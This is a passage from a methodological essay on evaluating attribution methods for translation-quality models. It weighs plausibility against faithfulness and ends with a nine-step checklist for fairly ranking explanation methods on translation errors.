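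A survey, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), likewise lists the area under the precision–recall curve, measured against human rationales, as a test of plausibility.

If a method is meant only to be plausible, that is, to match human judgement, it does not matter how it does so, and the objections about irrelevant detectors and models that ignore errors no longer apply. Unequal tuning and biased labels are still problems, because they can also distort a ranking by plausibility. This defence works only for those who claim no more than plausibility, and the organisers of the 2021 competition claimed more.

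A high score is not evidence against faithfulness either. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared explanation methods on several language tasks and concluded that a method could be both faithful and plausible, although researchers often assume a trade-off. The paper offers only modest support because it judged plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4. For a quality model that does rely on translation errors, though, faithfulness and plausibility coincide, and the practical task is to show that the model relies on those errors.

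### A checklist for ranking methods

A ranking of attribution methods on translation errors is defensible if the experimenter does the following:

1. Say whether the ranking concerns error detection, plausibility or faithfulness. The first two need only sound labels and fair tuning.
2. Run every method on the same quality model and the same sentences, then repeat the comparison on several training runs of that model.
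3. Test what the model reacts to. Give it mismatched sources, reversed meanings and harmless edits, and publish the changes in score.
4. Select sentences that the model itself scores low. For a claim about faithfulness, use planted errors and keep those that lower the score.
5. Include detectors that cannot explain the model, such as the translation system's word probabilities, and a control model trained on shuffled ratings.
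6. Give each method the same number of settings and the same labelled sentences for choosing among them. Report the results without any labels as well.
7. Score the explanations against at least two sources of labels, correct for chance within each sentence, and treat methods as tied if their order changes with the labels.
8. Plant some features that are not errors, such as a learned penalty for numerals, and check that the method highlights them.
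9. Add a deletion test, and say which methods it favours.
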